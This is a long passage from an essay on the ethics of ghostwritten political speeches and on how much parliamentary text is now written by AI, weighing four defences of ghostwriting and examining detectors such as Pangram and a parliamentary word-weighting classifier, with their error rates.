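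The second step is weaker. The students still had some doubts about whether using a speechwriter was acceptable, and they were more sceptical of speakers who gave the writer no credit. Most also assumed that the speaker takes an active part in developing the material. Listeners can therefore know that speechwriters are common and still wrongly believe that a speaker helped develop the speech. Knapp and Hulbert describe the head of a $50 billion company who read a thoughtful talk on the ethical issues facing her industry. Afterwards her speechwriter apologised to the host for her delivery, explaining that he had finished late and she had not seen the text beforehand. If her audience had the same expectations as the students, most of them would have realised that she had a writer but wrongly assumed that she had helped develop the talk.

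In a passage from the 1980s quoted by Świątczak-Wasilewska, Jerry Tarver, who trained speechwriters, imagined a speaker ending by thanking the person who wrote the speech. He thought this would badly weaken most speeches. If listeners already knew about the ghostwriter and did not mind, the thanks should do no harm. One could fairly reply that film audiences know about stunt doubles and still don't want one to take a bow in the middle of a chase. But film audiences don't go on to vote for the actor because of the chase, as listeners might vote for a politician because of a speech.

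Listeners who know how speeches are written in one setting may also not know what is normal in another. Pro Rhetoric's *It's speechwriting, not lip-synching* (2019), a post on a website for professional speechwriters, responds to a letter from a politician dismayed by a fellow elected official's speech at a graduation ceremony. It says, to reassure the politician, that visiting dignitaries do not commonly read out remarks written by their hosts. If even an elected official is unsure what is normal, ordinary listeners must often be guessing. Norms are even less settled on social media. In 2013 Barack Obama handed his Twitter account, which came to have about 29.5 million followers, to a lobbying organisation that grew out of his campaign. Knapp and Hulbert say that nobody announced the change and followers hardly noticed. People who knew that Obama had speechwriters could easily have believed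 that he still had some say over messages under his name.

The convention defence does not excuse the health minister. The nurses know that ministers have speechwriters, and they may well assume that somebody else chose the phrase about the blanket, but they still believe that the man on the trolley was the minister's father. Audiences do expect invented autobiography in stand-up comedy. If they expected it from ministers too, the minister would deceive nobody, but he would also have no reason to tell the story, since it moves the nurses only if they think it happened to him.

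### "The speaker made the words his own"

According to the adoption defence, listeners are right to take a speech as the minister's own position, whoever wrote the words, as long as he has read the draft, corrected it and stood by it. *What Do Blog Readers Think*, a survey about ghostwritten blogs, describes a common version of this argument, in which busy politicians and executives can be authentic by supplying the main ideas and giving final approval. It cites, among others, J. Jeffery Auer, a speech scholar who took part with Bormann in a 1984 exchange on ghostwriting. Auer's criticism supports the defenders' view that it matters much less who did the drafting if the ideas and the approval are the speaker's.

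The Los Angeles Times' *The Art of Fitting Words to the Man* describes how William C. Hudson, a ghostwriter, coined the slogan "A public office is a public trust" for Grover Cleveland, who later became president. When Cleveland saw it, he asked where he had said that. Hudson told him that he had said it dozens of times, only at greater length, and Cleveland agreed that it was what he believed. It is hard to see whom this deceived, since voters who read the slogan learned something true about Cleveland's opinions, and learned it faster than they would have from his own prose.

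Professional communicators mostly accept the defence, with conditions. Gallicano, Brett and Hopp (2013), in *Is Ghost Blogging Like Speechwriting*, surveyed 291 public relations practitioners, and 71.1 percent supported organisational blogs with an undisclosed ghostwriter, provided that the named author supplied the ideas and approved the content. Świątczak-Wasilewska's speechwriters were stricter about collaboration. One who wrote for a Swedish prime minister described "hours and hours of dialogue", and others thought that ethical problems begin when the writer and the speaker work together too little. Both groups have an interest in the answer, and speechwriters may not always want as much collaboration as they recommend. Pro Rhetoric's *From "Oratorical Inflation" … to Rhetorical Recession* describes a Washington speechwriter's complaint that Stewart Udall would read the first line or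 two of a speech and improvise the rest. The writer preferred a speaker who would "read it like a man", as most speechwriters still do, according to the article.

A speaker who has not read the text beforehand has adopted very little of it. During his 1920 presidential campaign, Warren Harding stopped agreeing with a speech as he delivered it. Knapp and Hulbert quote him telling the crowd, "I didn't write this speech and I don't believe what I just said," so his listeners knew the views were not his. Ron Paul, a congressman who ran for president in 2012, had years earlier put his name on newsletters containing racist passages. He said he had neither written nor approved the passages and did not know who had. If so, he had lent his name to views he had never adopted, and subscribers who took them for his opinions had been misled for years.

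Even if a speaker reads the draft carefully, that does not fully answer Bormann's objection. Speakers can adopt opinions and promises written by someone else, because a person can come to hold an opinion or make a promise by agreeing to it. Most of Riley and Brown's students seem to have thought along these lines, since they held the speaker responsible for commitments in a speech regardless of who had written it. But approving a joke or a learned paragraph doesn't make the speaker witty or learned. Voters who take the joke as evidence of the candidate's wit are just as mistaken if the candidate sincerely approves of it.

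The minister can read his speechwriter's claim that nurses deserve better pay, decide that he agrees, and make the view his own, but agreeing can't make it true that he spent that night in the corridor. His careful reading of the draft counts against him, because he had time to notice that the story was false. If he had first seen the story at the lectern, he could have done what Harding did.

### "He was speaking for the ministry"

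Office-holders often speak for an institution rather than for themselves. When a finance minister presents a budget, the words commit a government, and dozens of officials may have worked on them. According to the office defence, listeners understand this and do not treat the speech as evidence of the minister's own thinking, so it cannot mislead them about that. Knapp and Hulbert trace the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who called people who speak on behalf of others "artificial" or "feigned" persons. For the same reason, the Canadian Speaker in 1956 let ministers read their policy speeches but expected backbenchers to speak without a script.

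Defenders often compare ghostwriters to other specialists. In 1992, the communication scholar Matthew Seeger listed the assumptions behind corporate speechwriting, including that using a ghostwriter differs little from using an accountant or an engineer. An American business speechwriter told Świątczak-Wasilewska, "You wouldn't take out your own gall bladder." The comparison explains why a busy person might want help. But people judge politicians by how they talk, as Bormann pointed out, whereas they don't judge a patient's character by the surgeon's work.

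The office defence works best for statements that would be much the same whoever held the post, such as a company's earnings report or a government's position on a treaty. It works worst in an election campaign, because a candidate may not hold the office yet and voters are trying to decide what sort of person should. Bormann's most quoted passage is about a candidate, so the office defence largely fails to answer the case he cared about most. His argument has much less force against a budget statement.

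The defence also depends on the writer working for the institution. In 2014 reporters discovered that a letter from Scott Pruitt, the attorney general of Oklahoma, to the federal Environmental Protection Agency closely followed a draft from Devon Energy, an energy company with money at stake. The letter accused the agency of overestimating air pollution from energy companies in the state. Because it was on government stationery, it appeared to give the state's view, and readers could not tell that the company had drafted it. Knapp and Hulbert quote a former attorney general of Oregon, David Frohnmayer, who said that learning of such an arrangement "makes you feel used". Pruitt may have agreed with every word, in which case the letter stated his opinion, but his agreement would not give the public a reason to treat it as the independent judgement of his office.

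The health minister cannot use this defence for the corridor story, because when he says "my father" he is asking the nurses to listen to him as a person. For most of the speech he may well have been speaking for the department, and the nurses would have understood the staffing figures that way. He could have stayed within his official role by reporting what patients had told the department, though the speech would have been less engaging.

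### "The public gets better speeches"

Someone could accept Bormann's whole argument and still argue that ghostwriting is worth it. Politicians are short of time and many of them write badly, while citizens need to understand what their government is doing. According to Knapp and Hulbert, Abraham Lincoln made an average of 16 speeches a year as president, Harry Truman 88 and Bill Clinton 550. Nobody could write 550 good speeches a year and also be president. Scripts can also help the press. Jimmy Carter preferred talking points until aides convinced him that reporters would be more accurate if they had a full text.

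A sceptic might answer that presidents could give fewer speeches. Knapp and Hulbert list turning down an invitation among the alternatives to hiring a ghostwriter, but they think the usual result would be less communication from busy officials, which they count as a loss. Whether it is a loss depends on the speeches. A clear explanation of a new tax is valuable to the people who will pay it, but probably few people would miss one more set of congratulatory remarks.

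Ghostwriting doesn't guarantee clarity either. After the White House separated its speechwriters from policymaking, they often knew too little to explain decisions accurately, according to research that Świątczak-Wasilewska cites. Speakers who don't draft their own speeches can also lose a chance to find out what they don't understand. That makes it harder to answer questions afterwards, as the Earl of Crawford warned the Lords in 1936.

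Making a speech better rarely requires deception. The minister could have said that a member of his staff had spent a night in a hospital corridor with her father. This is true, just as short and makes the same point about nurses. The speech would lose some force, but only because the nurses would no longer believe something false. His speechwriter could also have asked whether anything similar had happened to him.

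### The writer's share of the blame

Robert T. Oliver, who wrote for South Korean officials for 14 years, compared ghostwriters to lawyers, who can properly defend clients they believe to be guilty. In an interview with Einhorn, quoted by Knapp and Hulbert, he said that if someone wrote for a member of the American Nazi Party, he would consider the speaker unethical but not the writer. But he said he would resign before writing against his own most important convictions. Several of the political speechwriters in Świątczak-Wasilewska's research took a similar view, and one who wrote for a Dutch prime minister said he had written things he did not believe "a million times".

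The comparison with lawyers is a reasonable defence of writing in support of opinions the writer doesn't share. Listeners want the speaker's opinion, so the writer's private disagreement doesn't mislead them. But the comparison doesn't justify the corridor story. Lawyers may argue for a doubtful client, but the minister's speechwriter did something much closer to writing a false first-person account of events for a witness to give, which lawyers may not do.

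She may have felt that she was only doing her job well. Speechwriters prize the ability to make a text sound like a particular person. The ancient Greeks called this *ethopoeia*, and Lysias was famous for it. *Ghosting Authenticity* (Bruss, 2011), a study of how corporate speechwriters do this, treats plausibility as the main aim of such character portrayal. But the better a writer makes an invented story sound like the minister, the more confidently listeners will believe that it happened to him.

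Some critics think ghostwriting also wrongs the writer. In the doctoral dissertation *Ghostwriting as a Critical Lens*, Grimm (2022) finds "inherent deceit" in ghostwriting and argues that it devalues the labour of writing. Grimm wrote company blog posts as a graduate student and recalls feeling "dirty" when one appeared without his name on it. His complaint about credit is separate from Bormann's concern about voters. A writer who agrees to the arrangement and gets paid may have settled the question of credit with the client, but the audience was not part of that agreement.

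### When ghostwriting is acceptable

Knapp and Hulbert offer six questions for judging a case and deliberately leave the answers to the reader. They ask whether the work is ghostwriting at all, why the client used a ghostwriter and what else the client could have done, whose interests are at stake, what consequences the decision may have, what principles or duties apply, and how the arrangement affects the client's authenticity. The questions can guide a reader's thinking, but two people could answer all six and still reach different verdicts.

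They come closer to a rule at the end of the book, where they compare how willing a speaker would be to admit using a ghostwriter with how betrayed the audience would feel on finding out. A senator would probably admit that an assistant wrote a holiday greeting on Facebook, and few readers would care. Someone who hired a professional to write their dating-site messages would probably deny it, and the recipient would care a great deal. This is a good practical test, and the health minister fails it, because he would hardly tell the nurses whose father it was. The test isn't perfect, because voters who have grown cynical may not feel betrayed by a politician who is still deceiving them.

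The book's conclusion describes ghostwriting as "built on deceit" almost by definition, but soon afterwards calls it an accepted and valuable service in many settings. This tension probably comes from the book's definition, which counts something as ghostwriting only if both parties agree to keep the writer's role invisible. Presidential speechwriters with newspaper profiles and bestselling memoirs barely fit that definition. Bormann's charge is too sweeping if the word is used more broadly to include them. A ghostwritten speech need not deceive anyone if listeners know roughly how such speeches are produced and the speaker has done what they assume. But Bormann was right that listeners who know a speechwriter exists can still get a false impression of the speaker's abilities, effort or life.

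Each defence therefore holds only under certain conditions:

| Defence | What the audience must know | What the speaker must do | What must be true of the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | That speakers like this one use writers in this setting, and roughly how much the writers do | As much as listeners expect, which for most of Riley and Brown's students included helping to develop the material | The writer is the kind of helper listeners have in mind, usually a member of staff |
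| Adoption | That the speech states the speaker's position and is weak evidence of the speaker's talent | Read the text beforehand, correct it and stand by it | The writer gets any facts about the speaker's life from the speaker |
| Office | That the speaker is speaking for an institution | Have the authority to commit the institution, and keep to that role | The writer works for the institution and not for an outside interest |
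| Better speeches | Nothing about authorship, as long as they can rely on what they hear | Understand the subject well enough to answer questions | The writer knows the policy well enough to explain it accurately |

The convention defence is the weakest of the four for AI-written speeches, because listeners may know that ministers employ speechwriters without knowing that an LLM wrote the text or how little the minister contributed. The adoption and office defences can still apply if the minister reads the text and stands by it, and the department checks it. But an LLM can invent a touching story about a father in a hospital corridor, and the minister may be the only person able to notice that it never happened.

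## How much political speech is written by AI, and can anyone tell?

The first politicians to deliver AI-written speeches disclosed it. On 20 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, the Conservative MP Luke Evans read the British House of Commons a passage about the country's resilience. It included a quotation about success not being final, attributed to Winston Churchill, which Churchill scholars have never traced to him. Hansard's *Christmas Adjournment Debate* (2022) records a Labour member, Kevin Brennan, asking whether Evans or AI had written the passage. Evans replied that ChatGPT had. Evans claims on his website to be the first MP to give an AI-written speech in the Commons, and PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* credits him with the first in Parliament.

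A month later Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat from Massachusetts, did much the same in the US House of Representatives. ChatGPT wrote his speech of about a hundred words on a bill to set up an AI research centre with Israel, and his office told reporters so. Neither man lost anything by being open, because a demonstration only works if the audience learns of it. Politicians who use an LLM just to save an hour don't have that reason to disclose it.

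In the summer of 2025, Mike Reader, a Labour MP, told PoliticsHome that many colleagues used tools like ChatGPT every day to draft letters and speeches, and that he and his staff played "ChatGPT Bingo" to spot the results. In September 2026 the Conservative Sandra Cobena said much the same of Canada's parliament, though other members denied using AI to generate what they said, according to *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), a report by The Canadian Press. Her colleague Luc Berthold uses AI for research and will keep a sentence it writes if it is really good. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) recounts that two months later someone photographed a special adviser in Britain editing a speech with ChatGPT, and Downing Street had to issue a statement.

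Politicians usually cite workload as their reason for using AI. Reader wrote *I use AI as an MP* for The House after a fellow train passenger photographed him using ChatGPT to refine a reply to a constituent. He says that he gets more than 500 emails a week, that his office has given the tool his policies and "red lines", and that a person checks and edits every reply. Charlotte Nichols, another Labour MP, avoids AI but understands the temptation to use it. She told PoliticsHome that the public expects too much of MPs' offices, that they need twice the staff they have, and that she employs nobody to handle communications. AI may also be adding to the workload. Davey argues that more people write to their MPs because LLMs have made it much easier.

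These are mostly reasons for using AI on letters, since MPs have to answer constituents but few backbenchers have to make any particular speech. Some MPs doubt that AI saves much time if they check its work properly. Nichols said that checking everything "sounds like more work, not less", and Noah Law, who uses ChatGPT for research, said the extra checks can make it slower. AI saves the most time for members who skip the checks, but they risk reading out a chatbot's remarks, as Bill Oliver did in New Brunswick.

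### A detector that adds up words

Listeners can't be relied on to recognize AI-written text. In most of the research reviewed in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026), people distinguish LLM text from human text correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Suvanto and colleagues built a detector for parliamentary writing, with separate English and Swedish versions. It is simple enough that anyone can follow the arithmetic behind a result.

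The researchers started with 1,400 texts in each language from 2014 to 2020, before most people could use an LLM. Google's Gemini summarized each text. In a new session, an LLM wrote a full text from the summary alone, much as it might for an aide who typed in a few key points. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions, while Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini each wrote half of the English ones. The researchers split the human and AI texts into paragraphs and dropped those under 30 words. They trained the detector on four-fifths of the remaining paragraphs and kept the rest to test it.

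The detector uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words. Each starts with a weight

w = (a − h) / (a + h),

where a is the number of times it occurs in the AI-written paragraphs and h the number of times it occurs in the human ones. A word that occurs 30 times in AI-written paragraphs and 10 times in human ones starts at +0.5, and a word that only the humans used starts at −1. The software then classifies the training paragraphs and corrects the weights. Words in human paragraphs that it wrongly labelled AI-written lose weight, and words in AI-written paragraphs that it missed gain weight. After many rounds of this, the researchers keep the set of weights that did best on paragraphs outside the training set.

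To classify a new text, the software adds up the weights of all the words and pairs in it, together with a constant:

s = α + Σ wᵢ fᵢ,

where fᵢ is the number of times feature i occurs and α is the constant. If s is zero or more, the detector labels the text AI-written, and if s is negative, human-written.

One AI-written sentence in the test set, about the government working with partners to promote peace and prosperity, scored about 13.6. It contained "United Kingdom", which the LLMs used more often than "UK". Changing that one term lowered the score to 8.8, and replacing several other words with synonyms as well lowered it to 2.94, still on the AI side. When the researchers asked Gemini to make the text sound more human, it got the score just below zero, but only by restructuring the text and making it much shorter. A human-written passage about a whaling conference scored −11.8 even though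 it contained "constructive", a strong marker of AI text. So no single word determines the result unless the text is very short.

The English detector classified 95 percent of the test paragraphs correctly, and the Swedish one 97 percent. But the English detector wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of human-written paragraphs as AI-written. If those errors fell at random, a statement with ten human-written paragraphs would have nearly an even chance of getting at least one false flag. When Suvanto and colleagues looked for texts with any AI-written paragraph, they therefore ignored paragraphs that scored within 5 of zero in English or within 7 in Swedish. Beyond those cut-offs, the detectors had been right at least 98 percent of the time.

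### What it found in London and Stockholm

Suvanto and colleagues ran the detectors on 4,209 British texts published from January 2021 to April 2026 and 13,565 Swedish ones from autumn 2021 to April 2026. They scored each text as a whole, then paragraph by paragraph.

| UK, by year | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged | Sweden, by session | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
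|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26 | 6.47% | 9.43% |

They also searched every text for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "language model", read the ones that contained them, and found no disclosure of AI use.

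The British texts are written statements, which government ministers issue to put an announcement on the record without making it in the chamber. Civil servants usually draft them, nobody reads them aloud, and backbenchers cannot issue them. Much of the coverage misdescribed them. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, a press release from the lead author's university, calls them motions, as does Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026), and Suvanto and colleagues sometimes do too. The headline of Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) calls the British and Swedish texts speeches and laws.

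The Swedish texts are motions, in which members of the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, propose that it should do something. The figures therefore compare what British departments publish with what individual Swedish politicians and their parties put forward. British civil servants already make wide use of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, according to PoliticsHome, so some AI text in their drafts would not be surprising. The departments' statements are also the kind of text for which the office defence of ghostwriting works best. The British figures are almost no evidence of whether an ordinary MP wrote a speech with AI, and the Swedish figures are better evidence, though they also concern written documents.

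The whole-text figure for Britain in 2026 also comes from very few documents. One false alarm made up 0.13 percent of the 2021 statements, so there were roughly 770 that year. At that rate, only a few hundred of the 4,209 statements can date from the first four months of 2026, and 2.1 percent of those is probably fewer than ten. The Swedish figure of 6.5 percent is much firmer because it represents about 200 motions.

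### How many of the flags are wrong?

ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so every British statement that the detector flagged from that year was almost certainly a false alarm. In its release, Chalmers reports that the detector made only one mistake on texts from 2021, which is true when it checks whole texts. But the release's most striking figure, almost one in ten Swedish motions, comes from the paragraph method, which makes more mistakes and flagged 2.35 percent of British statements from 2021.

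It is possible to estimate how many of the 2026 flags are wrong by assuming that the method still flags 2.35 percent of human-written statements and catches every statement with AI text in it. If p is the true share of statements with AI text, then

p + 0.0235 × (1 − p) = 0.1545,

which gives p ≈ 0.134. Out of 1,000 statements, about 134 would contain AI text and 866 would not. The method would flag all of the 134 and about 20 of the 866, so about 13 percent of its flags would be wrong. If it actually missed a fifth of the statements with AI text, the true share of such statements would be nearer 17 percent, and the share of wrong flags would hardly change.

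The method flagged 4.44 percent of statements in 2023. By the same calculation, slightly more than half of those flags would be wrong, because there was so little AI text to find. With the same software and settings, nearly seven out of eight flags would be right in 2026.

But the false positive rate may have changed. Nearly all of 2022 also came before ChatGPT, and the method flagged 3.51 percent of that year's statements. If we use that rate instead of the 2021 rate, about a fifth of the 2026 flags would be wrong. Holyrood reported that AI use by MPs had quadrupled in four years, which matches the rise in flags since 2022, but most of the 2022 flags were probably false alarms. The human-written English training texts also all date from Conservative-led governments, as do the 2021 statements. Labour took office in July 2024, and if its ministers and advisers favour words that are also common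 in LLM text, the change of government would have raised the number of flags even without any AI use.

The rise could also reflect which LLMs people were using. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 LLM versions rewrite thousands of scientific abstracts and trained a separate detector on each version's output. The detectors trained on OpenAI's three newest versions caught at most 0.2 percent of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-4, an older model. Suvanto and colleagues trained their detectors only on recent models. If the same problem affects parliamentary text, they may have missed a good deal of AI writing from 2023 and 2024, and some of the jump in 2026 may come from people switching to newer chatbots that the detectors can catch, rather than from more people using chatbots.

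Even so, at least part of the trend is real. The Swedish whole-text figures rose from one flagged motion in 2021–22 to about 200 in 2025–26, and without AI, only an extraordinary change in how Swedes write could explain that rise. Suvanto and colleagues also found that raising the English cut-off from 5 to about 8 would nearly eliminate false alarms while still classifying about 90 percent of the 2021 statements. The British paragraph figures use the looser cut-off, so 15.5 percent is best read as a rough estimate.

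### Speeches in five parliaments, and a sample from Wales

In September 2026 *The Economist* published an analysis of what politicians say in debates in the legislatures of Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States. According to The Canadian Press, it took contributions of more than 100 words from official parliamentary records and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram flagged as much as 20 percent of what Canadian members said on the floor in late 2025 as AI-generated, the second-highest rate. Smith adds that Canada was level with Australia, that the British House of Commons was at about a tenth, and that the House of Lords scored higher than the Commons. American campaign material seems to be in the same range. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) found that Pangram flagged 7.6 percent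 of its text samples, almost none of which carried any disclosure.

People who repeat these figures tend to overstate them. Davey writes that one in ten words spoken in Parliament "are AI generated", and Smith puts the Canadian figure at a fifth of all the words spoken in the House. The analysis left out contributions of 100 words or less, which include most interruptions and quick retorts. Members are least likely to script those, so AI's share of everything said is probably somewhat lower. A flag also doesn't show who used the AI. Canadian backbenchers often read out texts that other people prepared, so some may have delivered AI-written text without using a chatbot or knowing that anyone else had.

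Smith, who covers the Canadian parliament, had a different reason to wonder whether the figure was too high. Canadian members recite so many stock phrases that a detector might mistake party talking points for AI writing. This worry is sensible, and it can be tested. Politicians recited stock phrases long before 2022, so a detector that mistook them for AI writing would flag old speeches as well as new ones.

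Allen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, looked for AI-written text in speeches from the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. He paired 300 extracts from before ChatGPT with later ones of about the same length and from the same type of parliamentary business, then ran all 600 through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It flagged none of the older extracts and 43 of the newer ones, or 14.3 percent. Among the newer extracts, the share flagged rose from 1 percent in 2024–25 to 15 percent in early 2026 and 27 percent after the 2026 election. The flagged extracts came from all the major parties and included prepared answers from government ministers.

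Allen notes that he did not choose the extracts to represent all Senedd debate, so 14.3 percent is not an estimate of how much of that debate is AI-written. Pangram cannot check Welsh, so he could only use contributions in English. Splitting the sample into three periods also leaves small groups, and the last period follows an election that changed the membership, so the rise from 15 to 27 percent may partly reflect different members rather than changing habits. But the comparison with older speeches answers Smith's worry well, at least for Wales. If Pangram regularly misclassified political boilerplate as AI-written, it should have flagged some of the 300 extracts from before ChatGPT's release.

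### How far to trust Pangram

Pangram has done well in tests on other kinds of writing. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that it was the only tool they tested that could keep its false positive rate at or below half a percent without losing accuracy. Their human-written passages were blogs, consumer reviews, news articles, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, according to Chicago Booth, their business school. Epoch AI, a research group, compared three detectors on passages that people had written before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of the 495 passages, while its competitor Originality.ai flagged 19, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Pangram also flagged only one of the 5,000 human-written abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno gave it.

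Pangram is less reliable at catching AI text. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, it missed only 6.5 percent of the abstracts that GPT-5 had rewritten, but nearly 80 percent of those from Muse-Glimmer, a model Meta released in 2026. Newer models were not consistently harder to detect, so a detector's past success rate is a poor guide to how it will do on the next release. In the Epoch AI comparison, all three detectors caught nearly all the text that LLMs wrote from a simple prompt, but they missed more when the model had samples of a particular author's writing to imitate. A politician's office may have years of old speeches to give an LLM for this purpose.

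Detectors also disagree with one another. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a comparison on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written and half human. Another detector, GPTZero, labelled 118 of them differently. Of those, 108 were articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and GPTZero labelled human. At least one detector was wrong about each of the 118, but the comparison cannot show which.

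None of these tests used speeches, so Allen's 300 older extracts are the most relevant evidence on false alarms in debate. Even a perfect score on 300 texts is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent and Pangram flagged a tenth of a parliament's speeches, about 9 percent of the flagged speeches would be human-written. If the rate were as low as it was for the abstracts, almost none of them would be. Either way, most of the flags would be right, and Pangram would probably also have missed some AI-written speeches, especially those from models whose text it detects poorly. *The Economist*'s figures are therefore at least as likely to be too low as too high.

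Detector results reveal little about how politicians used AI. A speech can be flagged whether the member typed in only a topic and a side or gave an LLM two pages of careful notes. Detectors analyze the wording, which may look much the same in both cases.

### "I rise to speak"

The best-known accusation of this kind relied on a phrase rather than a detector. During a Commons debate in September 2025 on a bill to hand sovereignty over the Chagos Islands to Mauritius, Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative former security minister, complained that all he could hear from the Labour side was press releases generated by ChatGPT. His evidence, quoted in the Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*, was that they kept saying "I rise to speak", which he called an Americanism that British members don't use.

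Reader had pointed to the same phrase that summer. PoliticsHome found that members of the two Houses had used it 601 times so far in 2025, compared with 131 in the first eight months of 2024 and 227 in the same months of 2023. DESIblitz (2025) gives slightly later figures of 635 for 2025 so far and 231 for the whole of 2024.

Much of the contrast comes from choosing 2024 as the baseline. The general election that summer closed Parliament for about six weeks, which left members less time to speak. Compared with 2023, the increase is less than threefold instead of more than fourfold. The election also left the Commons with about half its members new, and new members may well prefer formal openings and copy them from one another. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase, and Reader's claim that ChatGPT often uses the phrase is easy to check by asking it for a speech. Still, MPs used the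 phrase 227 times in eight months of 2023, when few of them can have been using ChatGPT regularly, so plenty were probably saying it without help.

Counting many words at once is more reliable than counting one phrase. The Pimlico Journal, a British political magazine, tracked how often Commons speeches from 2007 to 2025 used words that ChatGPT overuses. TechRound reports that "underscores", "streamline" and "navigating" had all become much more common since 2022. A similar count for the US Congress compared the use of such words with their average in earlier years. The increase, measured in standard deviations, was far larger than ordinary variation, and it came mainly from the House of Representatives, where members make many one-minute speeches in honour of local people. Some of these speeches praised the "unwavering" commitment of retired firefighters and local artists.

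The markers became less common in 2025 but stayed above their old level. This is more likely because newer models overuse different words than because members of Congress used AI less that year. Nakajima and Mizuno found that the vocabulary of LLM-rewritten abstracts can change sharply from one model to the next. A fixed list of marker words therefore goes out of date, just as a detector does if nobody retrains it. Publishing the list speeds this up, because anyone who wants to hide their use of AI can delete the words on it.

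Marker words can show that a parliament's language has changed, but not that AI wrote any particular speech. Members said "I rise to speak" before ChatGPT, and some still use the phrase without AI's help. People may also be picking up words that are unusually common in the AI-written text they read, which would raise the counts even in speeches written without an LLM.

### Accusing a particular politician

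A detection error that barely affects a parliament's average can be serious for the member whose statement was misclassified. If a detector wrongly flags 20 statements in 1,000, a researcher can subtract 20 from the total without knowing which ones they are. But a journalist who wants to name a politician needs to know whether that politician's statement is one of the 20, and can't tell that from the total.

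Suvanto and colleagues warn that false accusations can do harm, citing research on students and scholars who have suffered severe stress and damage to their careers. That research also suggests that detectors are more likely to flag second-language and neurodivergent writers. This is a particular problem in a bilingual parliament like Canada's, where many members regularly speak in their second language. Those members also have good reason to ask an LLM to correct their grammar, so some may attract suspicion for a use that few people would object to.

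Politicians are better placed than students to dispute an accusation of using AI, but it is still hard to prove that a speech is their own. Allen describes how *The Economist* confronted an MP after Pangram flagged his speeches. The MP denied using AI, but said he and his assistant joked that his writing style was full of AI tropes. Allen finds this "wildly unconvincing", and he may well be right, but an MP who really wrote that way would have to say much the same thing. Doubts about detectors also help MPs who did read out a chatbot's draft, because they can deny it and cite known false positives.

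Tugendhat avoided having to prove his claim against any one member by accusing the Labour benches in general. No individual had to answer him, and none could clear their name. The accusation also gave him a reason to dismiss what Labour members had said about the Chagos Islands without replying to it, although an argument for a treaty is no weaker because an LLM phrased it.

A detector's flag is a reasonable basis for asking a politician how they wrote a speech, especially if the detector flags several of their speeches but none from before 2022. Only better evidence can show whether AI wrote it. Oliver supplied some by accident when he read the chatbot's remarks into the record. Otherwise, the proof is usually in drafts and chat history held only by the politician and whoever helped write the speech.

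## Who answers for a speech that AI wrote?

The usual answer is the politician, who adopted the words by choosing to deliver them. The argument has three steps:

1. Delivering a speech is the politician's own act. An LLM can produce the text, but the text does nothing in a parliament until a member chooses to read it out.
2. People answer for what they choose to do, even when they use somebody else's work or a machine to do it.
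3. The politician therefore answers for the speech, whoever or whatever composed it.

Politicians must answer for the speeches they deliver, whether Ted Sorensen or ChatGPT wrote them, so nobody needs to find out how a speech was written before holding the speaker to it. This includes speeches they have not read, because delivering an unread text is a choice, and a risky one. Bill Oliver therefore had to answer even for the chatbot's remarks, which nobody took as his opinion. The stricter view, that speakers adopt only what they have taken in, may still be the better test of whether a speech states someone's position. But if it also determined who must answer for a speech, politicians could avoid responsibility by not reading theirs.

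The second step has exceptions. A minister who quotes an official unemployment figure has a good excuse if statisticians later revise it, because it was reasonable to rely on them. The same is true if an aide took the figure from another reputable source that turned out to be wrong. This excuse doesn't cover an unchecked figure from an LLM, because chatbots are well known for producing false figures and their makers warn users about it.

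### Having to explain a speech and being able to

Accountability, as Bovens defines it, involves explanation, judgement and consequences. Adoption settles who should take the blame and face the consequences.

It also lets a forum question the content of a speech immediately. If a member claims that a bill will raise power prices by a tenth, opponents can demand the evidence without knowing who wrote the sentence. Questions about how the member prepared the speech have to wait until somebody becomes suspicious, which took about six weeks in Oliver's case.

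But a politician who adopts a speech may still be unable to answer questions about it well. People who work out an argument for themselves usually know where its figures came from and have thought of a few objections. Someone who typed a topic and a side into a chatbot may know little more about the argument than the audience does. The ministers whom the Earl of Crawford criticised for this in 1936 could at least ask their departments.

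Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that having the final say over a work is not enough to make someone its author. A person can write many prompts and pick the best result while still choosing only among possibilities the system provided. For Cao, an author's own reasons must shape the work as it develops, and the author must be able to reject the system's default direction and take the work elsewhere. Cao is writing about creative work, but a politician who shaped a speech this way with an LLM would also be much better prepared for questions. Adopting a speech requires far less than authoring it, because a politician becomes answerable for a speech by delivering it, however little thought went into it.

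Politicians who contributed little to a speech may also feel less obliged to explain themselves. *Owning what one did not make*, a paper on working with AI, hypothesizes that people who feel they had little influence over a text may see the system as its source and feel less answerable for it. The paper stresses that their actual duties would stay the same.

### Ebba Busch's false quotation

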